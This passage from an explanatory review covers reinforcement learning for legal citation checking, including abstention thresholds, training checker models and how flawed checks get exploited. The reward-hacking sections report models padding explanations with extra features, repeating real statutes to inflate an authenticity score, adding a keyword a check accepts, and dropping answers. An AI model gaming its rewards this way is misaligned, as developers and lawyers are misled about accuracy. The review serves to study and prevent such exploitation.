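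The prediction held well across the maths problems and six other set-ups with logic puzzles and computer code. No run ended in collapse when the average reward for trying was higher than the guaranteed reward. On the maths problems, collapse meant answering 20% of them or fewer. When the average reward for trying was slightly below the guaranteed reward, some runs recovered because the model became more accurate during training. When it was further below, runs collapsed in six of the seven set-ups, including the maths problems.

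This result is less encouraging than the simple theory. A model that judged each problem separately would still answer those on which it had high confidence, even if its average accuracy was below the threshold. The collapsed models abstained on nearly every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov also measured success by the share of problems the model answered, which doesn't show whether it abstained on the right ones.

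The threshold should therefore probably start below the model's current accuracy. About 93% of GPT-5.1's citations were correct by Liu and colleagues' narrow definition, so a threshold of 90% might be safe, while 95% could teach it to stop citing. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest making the guaranteed reward small at first and increasing it once accuracy has improved. On one set of logic puzzles, models trained this way kept giving the verdict that required proof on at least 67% of the puzzles where that verdict was correct. Models trained with the final rewards from the start did so on at most 47%.

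Another way to teach abstention is preference training. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combined better document retrieval with DPO for legal questions, and reported that the models learned to abstain when the documents didn't contain enough to answer. Its scores compared the wording of answers, and it left direct measures of hallucination to future work, so it provides little evidence about false citations.

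Errors by the checker shift the threshold too. Suppose it passes a share $m$ of false citations and rejects a share $f$ of correct ones. If a developer sets the penalty for a threshold of $t$, citing pays only when the model's confidence is above

$$p^* = \frac{t - m}{1 - m - f}$$

With a perfect checker, $p^*$ equals $t$. Misses lower it, which encourages guessing, and false alarms raise it. The table applies the formula to an intended threshold of 75%, using the error rates of the two Princeton agents from the previous section and a look-up that catches every false citation but rejects 10% of real ones:

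| Checker | Misses | False alarms | Citing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Look-up with gaps | 0% | 10% | 83% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 37% | 6% | 67% |
| GPT-5 agent | 16% | 37% | Never |

With the GPT-5 agent as the checker, the model would earn more by leaving out every citation, even those it was certain of. With the look-up, if the developer raised the intended threshold to 90%, even a citation that was certainly correct would earn nothing on average, because the 10% chance of losing 9 points would cancel out the 90% chance of gaining 1.

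These figures assume that the checker is equally likely to make a mistake on any citation. But a look-up raises most of its false alarms on unprinted cases, so its real threshold would be close to 75% for printed decisions and above 83% for unprinted ones.

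## Training the checker itself by reinforcement learning

A writing model can learn little from a checker that misses false citations or flags correct ones. Developers can try to improve the checker with reinforcement learning too. The checker then becomes the policy and receives a reward for correct verdicts on text it did not write.

No published study appears to have used legal citations to test a checker trained by reinforcement learning. Legal projects have instead trained the model that writes the text. Cai and colleagues, for example, used an existing general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as their judge. The evidence on trained checkers comes from encyclopedia claims, summaries and computer code.

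### From a labelled claim to a reward

Training starts with claims whose correct verdicts are known. The checker makes several attempts at each claim, writing out its reasoning and a verdict every time. A program compares these verdicts with the correct one, and GRPO makes the better attempts more probable. This method does not need people to write out the correct reasoning, which supervised fine-tuning would usually require.

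He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained a checker that also searches for evidence. It receives a claim, writes a plan and searches a fixed collection of documents up to three times. It then answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and lists the passages it relied on. The reward is

$$R = 2\,v\,\mathbb{I}(\hat{y}=y) + \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E \cup E^*|} + F$$

The first term rewards the right verdict, the second compares the listed passages $E$ with the reference passages $E^*$, and $F$ is 1 if the format is correct. The weight $v$ is 1 if the checker lists every reference passage, 0.5 if it lists more than half, and 0 otherwise. If the right verdict is "not enough information", $v$ is always 1.

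Suppose a claim is supported and the support lies in two passages:

| Checker's answer | Verdict | Evidence | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, both passages | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Supported, both passages and an irrelevant one | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Refuted, both passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Supported, one passage | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

The weight $v$ is meant to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Without it, one model began to skip evidence after about 60 training steps. But the rule also rewards a wrong verdict with complete evidence more than a right verdict with half the evidence. A checker that finds no evidence can earn the verdict points only by answering "not enough information". In law, this would be a cautious bias, because the checker would flag the citation instead of passing it.

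The table shows how often a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave the right verdict. The training claims came from the first two datasets.

| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 50% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| EX-FEVER | 43% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| FEVER | 63% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| SciFACT | 54% | 56% | 63% | 75% |
| HOVER | 62% | 61% | 64% | 74% |

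Reinforcement learning improved the checker's results on all five datasets, though only slightly on HOVER. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning barely helped. The gains from reinforcement learning were larger when both the verdict and the evidence had to be correct. On FEVER, that score rose from 19% to 49%.

SciFACT, which uses claims from research papers, is the closest of these tests to a specialised field like law. The trained model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 90% of the claims labelled "not enough information", but for only 11% of the supported claims and 15% of the refuted ones. The 90% partly reflects an easier test, because He and colleagues did not require complete evidence for that label.

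### Why a miss must cost more than a false alarm

He and colleagues tested their checker on equal numbers of each verdict, but false citations are rare in most briefs. If 2% of citations are false, a checker that approves everything is 98% accurate. The hypothetical checker from the earlier base-rate calculation, which catches 85% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, is only 94.8% accurate. With a reward of 1 point per correct verdict, the checker that approves everything would therefore score higher. Verdicts on false citations would have to count about three times as much to reverse that ranking.

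If a miss costs as much as $m$ false alarms, the checker does best by flagging every citation whose probability of being false is above

$$\frac{1}{1+m}$$

If missing a false citation is as bad as flagging a correct one, the checker should flag only citations that are more likely false than correct. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any citation with more than a 5% chance of being false.

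The mix of training examples has the same effect. Suppose half the citations are false in training but only 2% are in practice. A checker trained for plain accuracy will act as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and flag any citation with more than a 2% chance of being false. The threshold would be about 6% if the training mix matched LePhantomCite, the Princeton test set, where about a quarter of citations have an error.

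Raising the penalty for a miss doesn't work with standard GRPO. All the attempts in a group check the same citation, so if only the verdict counts, each attempt earns one of two rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages the same whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. Developers have to change the mix of examples or rescale the advantages afterwards.

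### Rewarding the checker for marking the right words

Su, Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a checker to mark the exact words that a source doesn't support (*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, 2026). They used *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model-written summaries, answers and descriptions in which people had marked the unsupported words.

The reward is an F1 score calculated over characters. If 40 characters are unsupported and the checker marks 50, including 30 of those 40, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its reward is 0.67. If the text has no errors, the reward is 1 if the checker marks nothing and 0 otherwise.

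Marking nothing in a clean text is much easier than marking exactly the right words in a flawed one, so GRPO pushes the checker towards finding no errors. Suppose a checker tries each of two texts eight times and marks nothing in four of the eight attempts at each. On the clean text, the empty answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On the flawed text, one attempt finds most of the error and gets a reward of 0.8, while the other seven get 0. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of +2.65 and the rest −0.38. Across both texts, the average advantage is +0.31 for marking nothing and −0.31 for marking something.

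Su and colleagues saw recall fall in this way during training. To correct this, they used class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), which halves the advantages on texts without errors. In the example, that reduces the bias from 0.31 to 0.06. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average F1 was 50.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 54.2% with GRPO and 55.9% with CAPO. Some of the gain over supervised fine-tuning may come from reasoning itself, since the supervised model answered without it.

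In another experiment, they removed the division by the standard deviation, so that the size of the reward mattered, and varied the reward for correctly marking nothing:

| Reward for correctly marking nothing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 49.4% |
| 0.1 | 53.6% | 52.3% |

Lowering this reward raised recall by 6.5 points and reduced precision by 10.5 points. None of the three settings had a higher F1 than CAPO.

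Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, worked on hard examples, from which GRPO learns nothing if every attempt scores zero. During training, a larger model points out faulty steps in a failed attempt and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer. The checker then tries again, with a lower reward for each extra round. After training, it works alone. The table gives their results on RAGTruth, with all trained versions built on the same 4-billion-parameter model:

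| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained for the task | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for the task | 41.8% | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 66.4% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| CAPO | 62.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from supervised fine-tuning. GRPO added only 1.5 points, and Dong and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary. LettuceDetect-Large, a detector that uses no reinforcement learning, scored 58.9% on the same test, slightly higher than the 58.3% scored by Su and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model.

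The small trained checkers beat GPT-5 on F1, but GPT-5 found more of the unsupported text. A lawyer who mainly worries about missed errors might prefer GPT-5, despite its many false alarms.

SOPO scored almost the same as supervised fine-tuning (an F1 of 84.8%, compared with 84.7%) when the task was only to decide whether an answer contained any error, which is closer to passing or flagging a citation. Precision rose from 83.4% to 88.0%, but recall fell from 86.0% to 81.9%, so the checker trained by reinforcement learning missed 18% of the flawed answers, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned checker.

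### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained an earlier checker, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models to comment on faults in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A program can't score free-form comments by checking them against a simple label, so the team used human rankings. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, described them, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT.

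CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers.

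Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, CriticGPT was more precise than standard ChatGPT but could be less thorough. It had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

To adjust the balance after training, the team generated 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest

$$\text{predicted quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

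A larger $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. A legal checker could offer a similar setting, so a firm could request more flags on an important brief without retraining the model. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

### Where legal labels would come from

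Training a legal checker would require many citations with reliable verdicts. Liu and colleagues set aside 910 of LePhantomCite's 1,300 items for training, and these 910 contain roughly 790 errors. Dong and colleagues had 15,090 training examples.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts. When the model being trained is itself a checker, it is rewarded for matching the labels, so a wrong label rewards a wrong verdict. If Liu and colleagues had left the 17 human errors in LePhantomCite's source briefs labelled as correct, a checker trained on those labels would have lost reward for finding them.

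Gaps in case databases also make it hard to label training examples. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a study that checked 40,840 model-written citations from several fields. If CourtListener could not match a legal citation, the researchers labelled it unverifiable instead of fabricated. This keeps real but obscure cases from being labelled as fabricated. But nonexistent cases won't match either, so a training set built this way would have few, if any, confirmed fabrications.

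Developers can also filter out doubtful labels. He et al. kept only the claims for which GPT-4o, given the evidence, returned exactly the right verdict and passages, about 70% of the total. This probably removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes claims that were correctly labelled but difficult. In law, those could include subtle misstatements of a holding, which a checker most needs to learn to detect.

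Verma's rule-based alterations may be the most practical source of labels. A developer could use the same rules to produce thousands of examples from public court opinions, and the models Verma tested often missed the altered pages. But the legal analysts did not agree with every label, so training would still reward some wrong verdicts.

### Planted errors and real ones

A checker can learn to recognise how someone planted the errors instead of learning to read the law. LePhantomCite would make this easy, because most of the model-written holdings in it are false and a checker could earn a high reward by rejecting them all. The checker could also learn that the planted wrong pages always come before the right one.

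The results from CriticGPT are more encouraging. Contractors planted bugs that were more severe and harder to spot than those ChatGPT produces naturally, yet training on them helped CriticGPT catch both kinds. Versions trained without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues had asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Lawyers could alter holdings and test them against an existing checker in the same way, though their time would be expensive.

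*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the generator, to write false answers for the checker to find. The checker examines each answer ten times. If it catches the error three times, the generator receives a reward of 0.7, and if it never catches the error, the generator receives nothing. The generator can exploit this reward by writing a true answer. If the checker wrongly flags that answer once in ten tries, the generator receives 0.9, the highest possible reward, and the checker then trains on a true statement labelled as false.

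To prevent this, Yang and colleagues rewarded the generator only when its answer lacked the known correct answer or mentioned a name found in neither the question nor the source. The generator then learned to refuse or write empty remarks, so they added a penalty for both. They report that small checkers trained this way can match or beat advanced models on RAGTruth and another dataset.

These safeguards would not work for many legal errors. Changing "reviewed de novo" to "reviewed for abuse of discretion" adds no new name, and a holding rarely has one short answer that a program can search for. A legal version would need another way to confirm that the altered statement is false.

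Training can also reward the checker for identifying the kind of error. *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that describe images, uses separate rewards for finding an error and for classifying it. In law, a checker trained this way would not earn the full reward if it flagged a wrong page number only because a database look-up failed.

### Text from newer models

RAGTruth dates from January 2024, so its errors come from models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may make different mistakes, and Naser's classifiers of scholarly references performed worse on references from models that were not in their training data.

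Su and colleagues studied a related kind of transfer by training their checker on two of RAGTruth's three tasks and testing it on the third. It still did better than GPT-4o-mini and was competitive with GPT-5-mini. Dong and colleagues' checker had average scores 1.4 to 3.4 points higher than GRPO's on four other datasets, but the comparison with CAPO was mixed. Neither result shows how well a checker trained on one model's legal writing would detect errors in another's.

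Legal knowledge probably helps a checker detect citation errors. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test of citation tasks, the legal model SaulLM-54B scored best at this. Its legal knowledge came from further pretraining on legal text, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add. Testing that would require training the same legal model with and without reinforcement learning, then comparing both versions' misses and false alarms on briefs from a model whose output neither had seen.

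## How models exploit a flawed check

The argument against rewarding a model for passing a citation check has three premises: the check is sometimes wrong, training leads the model to answers that the check misjudges, and the reward then rises while the quality of the answers falls. The first premise is well supported, since CourtListener fails to match about 10% of real citations and the GPT-5 agent missed 16% of the errors in LePhantomCite. But a check can make errors that never affect what a model learns to write, so the other two premises need evidence from training runs.

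That evidence is hard to get from briefs because nobody can compute a brief's true quality to compare with the reward. The cleanest experiment uses a task far from law, where a program can compute the correct score for every answer.

### An experiment with a computable truth

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked software from carrying out a request. The model had to cite the features responsible for each decision. The rules use ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can find the smallest sets of features that are enough to settle each decision.

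The true score is mainly an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that matter to the decision) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation covers). The researchers trained the model on flawed versions of this check and scored every answer with the exact version in the background.

One flawed check asked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored superfluous ones. Suppose that three features settle a decision:

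| Features cited | True score | Score from the flawed check |
|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1.00 | Full marks |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Less than full marks |
| The three, plus five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | Full marks |

The check ranks the padded explanation above the one with two features, although the padded one is worse. A legal equivalent would be a check that passes a string of eight cases because three support the point.

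All three premises held in this experiment. After 150 training steps, the flawed check gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.940 on rule sets it had not seen in training, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run with the flawed check ended at a true score of 0.639, while two runs with the exact check averaged 0.871. The model had learned to pad its explanations with more features, and the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second.

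The result also held for another check, which rewarded recall but not precision and so didn't penalize superfluous features either. It gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

### Selection error and optimistic checkers

To find out before training which checks would do harm, Arunkumar and colleagues measured two properties of each. One, selection error, is the probability that a check prefers the worse of two answers whose true scores differ, with a tie counting as half an error. In the table above, the check ranks one pair correctly, ties another and gets the third wrong, so its selection error on those three answers is 50%. On the researchers' larger set of specially written explanations, it was 20.8%.

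They also subtracted the true score from the check's score and averaged the result. A check is optimistic if this average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Optimism is harmless when it raises every score by the same amount, because this makes no difference under GRPO. It does harm when the check inflates the scores of bad answers that the model can easily produce.

| Flaw in the check | Selection error | True score after training |
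|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 30.8% | 0.641 |

Selection error alone doesn't predict how much a flawed check will harm a model. The check that scored only the decision had the highest selection error, yet the true score barely moved from its starting value of 0.731. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. A reward for citing cases that exist could likewise leave a model with nothing to learn from once it cites only real cases, even if those cases don't support its argument.

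The researchers combined these observations in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is how far a model's true score ends below that of a model trained on the exact check. The selection error is $s$, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which answers to the same prompt earned different rewards. In a fit to only 13 runs, the constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic check did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. An optimistic check rewards a particular bad habit, whereas a pessimistic one wastes part of the training by failing to reward some good answers.

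Some flaws did no measurable harm. The researchers deleted one rule from a check's copy of the rules, much as a legal checker might work from outdated law. The models trained with this check scored 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as with the exact check, because the flawed check still ranked most explanations correctly.

A check that used a language model, Claude Haiku, was also harmless in the single run that tested it. The researchers had informally expected trouble because Haiku's scores were too high at the start of training (0.884, against a true score of 0.731). But its selection error was only 9.0%, and the trained model scored 0.865. This is weak support for using model judges in law, because Haiku replaced only the program that reads which features an explanation cites. A model judging legal citations has to decide whether an opinion supports a claim, and the models in Verma's tests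 often mistook a related page for a supporting one.

### How well the result replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training set-ups. In all ten runs, the model trained on the check that ignores superfluous features ended below the model trained on the exact check, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable.

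The damage was 0.218 in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the difference. The constants in the damage formula also changed, so a developer can't use them to forecast the damage to a legal model.

Starting ability did matter in one comparison. More preliminary training raised Phi-3.5-mini's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need some competence before it can exploit a check, in which case stronger models would be more likely to do so. This is a guess, because the experiment included no model above 4 billion parameters.

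In this task, each explanation drew on a fixed list of ten features whose relevance a program could calculate. A legal argument, by contrast, can rest on any of millions of decisions, and lawyers sometimes disagree about what those decisions hold. So although the experiment shows how exploitation works, it provides little evidence of how often models would exploit a citation check.

### Paying for the look of legal writing

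Two experiments used legal text. In *Better Call Reward*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for three surface features: citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions on topics such as hearsay, jurisdiction and contract clauses.

After training, accuracy fell from 0.500, which is what guessing would give, to 0.072 because the model had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses containing the required line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test the trained model got one out of five right, so the experiment doesn't show whether its legal ability changed.

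The paper offers a proof that never answering is the best strategy under this reward. It estimates that a bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. But a long response would score the same with or without an answer at the end. The proof therefore shows only that leaving out the answer does not lower the score, not that the model learned to avoid answering.

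The length limit is a simpler explanation. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was instructed to put its answer on the last line. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens could hold. Responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. Many responses may therefore have reached the limit before giving an answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations and that testing the same model with a higher limit would help.

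If the length limit cut the answers off, a developer could restore many of them by raising the limit or asking for the answer first. If the model learned to avoid committing to an answer, more space would produce only longer evasions. In both cases, training rewarded text that crowded out or replaced the answer, so the experiment is an example of reward hacking, though an extreme one because no part of the reward depended on the truth. The result came from one model and one training run.

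The researchers also checked the citation format in the trained model's responses to 84 questions. A program extracted 12 case names, and all 12 passed. This was almost inevitable, because a name passed if each party had at least three letters. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and *Shoe v. Washington* is probably a shortened form of the real *International Shoe v. Washington*. A format check can't distinguish invented names from real ones, and the researchers did not look the names up in a case database, so the result doesn't measure how often the model invented cases.

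The same format check would also reject genuine citations, because it accepted reporter volumes only up to 600 and the third series of the Federal Reporter runs past 900. A real decision at "830 F.3d" would fail, even though the check passed *Boxx v. Long*. If a developer used this check as a reward, it would discourage the model from citing real federal decisions in hundreds of volumes.

### Raising the score by repetition

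Hu and colleagues give a more realistic example, because their reward did check the law. For each statute that their model cited, a program extracted the name, number and quoted text and found the closest match in a database of real statutes. The citation counted as authentic only if the quoted text appeared in the official version and the name and number matched. The reward was the share of citations that passed:

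$$R = \frac{\text{authentic citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

An answer with no citations earned zero. Repeated citations counted each time, so a model could exploit the formula even if every verdict was correct. Suppose an answer has 10 citations and 2 are false, so it is 80% authentic. If the model adds 10 repeats of the real ones, 18 of 20 citations are authentic, and the reward rises to 90% even though the two false citations are still there.

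Hu and colleagues tested whether a model would learn this trick. They started from the same fine-tuned model and trained it with this reward in two ways, either keeping the reward on throughout or retiring it when it stopped helping:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Reward kept on | Reward retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
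| Statute citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

With the reward kept on, the model cited nearly four times as many statutes per answer, largely by repeating itself. A developer who watched only the reward would have concluded that the share of false citations had dropped from 46% to 7%.

Part of that improvement may be real, because the averages imply that false citations fell from roughly 1.5 per answer before training to 0.8 afterwards. If the number had stayed at 1.5, the extra citations alone would have raised the authentic share from 54% to about 88%. Repetition can therefore explain most of the rise, and the drop in false citations can explain the rest. These estimates are rough because an average of percentages can differ from a percentage calculated from averages.

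The training made the answers more repetitive and the reward misleading, but it did not make the model measurably worse at choosing the law. The score for applying the right statutes barely changed, so the third premise fails in its strong form. The repetition still creates more work, since someone has to read and check a document with four times as many citations.

### When random mistakes are tolerable

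Some researchers think developers worry too much about imperfect checks. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports several experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the verdicts. In one by Lv and colleagues, a maths model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups of answers kept the best result within two points of that from clean training.

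A short calculation shows why such errors can be tolerable. Suppose that a checker passes a share $m$ of false citations and rejects a share $f$ of correct ones, and that its mistakes are random. If a pass earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, a correct citation earns $1-f$ on average and a false one earns $m$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - m - f$$

As long as $J$ is above zero, correct citations receive more reward on average than false ones, so training still moves the model toward correct citations, though more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing useful, and below zero it learns to prefer false citations.

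The legal checkers look usable by this measure. An existence look-up that catches every fabricated case and rejects 10% of real ones has a $J$ of 0.90. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 has a $J$ of about 0.57, and the GPT-5 agent has about 0.47. These values compare a correct citation with a false one, so they don't show whether the model would get more reward by leaving the citation out, which depends on the penalty.

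However, random errors sometimes do considerable harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, misreading 15% of features meant that about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading, because each explanation involved ten features. The training algorithm also mattered. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates, the same amount of noise reduced the true score to 0.083.

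Systematic errors in a checker are more dangerous than random ones. If a checker passes 10% of false citations at random, a model can't learn which ones will pass. If it instead passes every false citation of one recognisable kind, and that kind initially makes up 10% of the total, the error rate starts out the same, but the model can learn to write more of that kind until most of its false citations pass.

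Egashira and colleagues tested this by training models on arithmetic. With a sound check, the trained model was right 85.6% of the time. When the check also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the check accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because using the word had too small an advantage over answering properly. In another experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to accept responses that opened as if they were about to reason. After training, 94% of the responses consisted only of "Thought Process:".

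Most known flaws in citation checks are systematic. A look-up of names and numbers accepts every real case that a model cites for the wrong point. CourtListener fails to match the same unpublished decisions each time. Verma's judges tended to approve pages on a related subject. A high $J$ on a fixed set of citations is therefore falsely reassuring, since the model can shift toward errors that the check misses.

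### When training misses the gap

A model can exploit a persistent mistake in a check only if it can turn that mistake into a habit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with GRPO on 250 programming tasks. One version of the training rewarded any program that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 different tests per task and accepted far fewer wrong programs. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version five times.

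The original tests overstated the model's performance by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, judged nearly half to be wrong, and attributed the other failures to faults in the tests. Yet on new tasks, models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the stricter tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference.

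The check was wrong in the same way each time, but training didn't increase the share of wrong programs that earned rewards. Most of the evidence suggests the models kept making mistakes they had made before training. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were all different from one another. The weak tests let through individual mistakes, but no general trick worked on every task.

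Suppose a citation checker's database wrongly lists "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". A model could cite the case without penalty, but it would seem relevant only to certain disputes about flights and deadlines. In contrast, a model could raise its reward on almost any prompt by repeating a real statute or adding famous cases. Developers should probably worry more about the flaw that rewards this padding, even if both count equally as checker errors.

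Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, although doubling the training time didn't change the pattern. A larger model might exploit the check in ways these didn't.

### Why the reward can rise while quality falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted mistakes make a model worse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks.) Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is

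$$C = p(1-q)$$

Suppose a checker accepts half of a model's answers at first and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. Training then raises the acceptance rate to 80%. If 40% of the accepted answers are now wrong, 48% of all answers are correct, and the model has improved despite some exploitation. If 60% are wrong, only 32% of all answers are correct, even though the reward is the same as in the first case.

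Which of these happens can depend on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simple simulation, when 10% were wrong, both the reward and the share of correct answers rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. Wrong answers that are already common get more reward in total, so training tends to reinforce them. A developer might therefore reduce the risk by removing most of a model's false citations before reinforcement learning, for example through supervised fine-tuning, though the simulation is much simpler than a legal model.

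Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a series of digits. The check covered only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to make cheating easy, so a gap this large is possible but not necessarily typical.

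They also proved that the training record alone can't reveal this problem. A checker could accept the same answers whether all of them are right or some are wrong. The prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be identical, so analyzing them can't distinguish the two cases. A developer needs outside information about which answers are correct. In practice, a sudden rise in the number of citations can arouse suspicion, as it should have in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but someone still has to read the citations to know whether they are padding.

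### Counting distinct citations

The most obvious fix for Hu and colleagues' reward is to count each statute only once. In the example with 10 citations, the authentic share would then stay at 80% no matter how often the model repeated the real ones. Hu and colleagues don't report testing this change.

Counting each distinct citation once is easy and worth doing, but it only stops models from gaining by repeating a citation. It would not prevent the dilution that Baichuan-M3's developers described, because 10 different real but irrelevant statutes would raise the share to 90% again. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward that ignores superfluous reasons. In law, that means checking whether each citation supports the point, which is much harder than removing duplicates.

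*Better Call Reward* proposes basing the reward on the number of citations found in a case database instead of the total number of citations. This would remove the reward for citing *Boxx v. Long* if no such case exists. A model could still increase its reward by citing real cases at random. The researchers haven't tested the proposal.

### Auditing the checker before training

Developers can test a check on prepared answers before using it as a reward, a remedy with some of the best evidence. An audit and a short pilot run by Arunkumar and colleagues indicated which checks would lead models to pad their answers, which would stop helping them learn, and which would do little harm. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. The count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation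 of 0.80. It didn't predict damage, but almost none occurred.

An audit can also expose a poor checker with little effort. In *Gaia2*, a test of software agents, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two checkers on 450 runs that people had labelled. A language model working alone had a precision of 53%, while a checker that combined exact rules with a language model reached 99%.

The prepared answers used to test a citation check should include examples of the tricks a model might learn. Each correct passage could have one version with repeated citations, one with irrelevant cases added, one with a wrong page number and one with the citation removed. The developer would then count how often the check scores a worse version above the correct one. An ordinary test set of single citations would not show that repeating a citation raises the score.

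The audit may go out of date as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* reports a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. These figures don't come from reinforcement learning, so they show only that the risk exists. During training, a developer could repeat the audit on the model's latest answers.

### Retiring a reward

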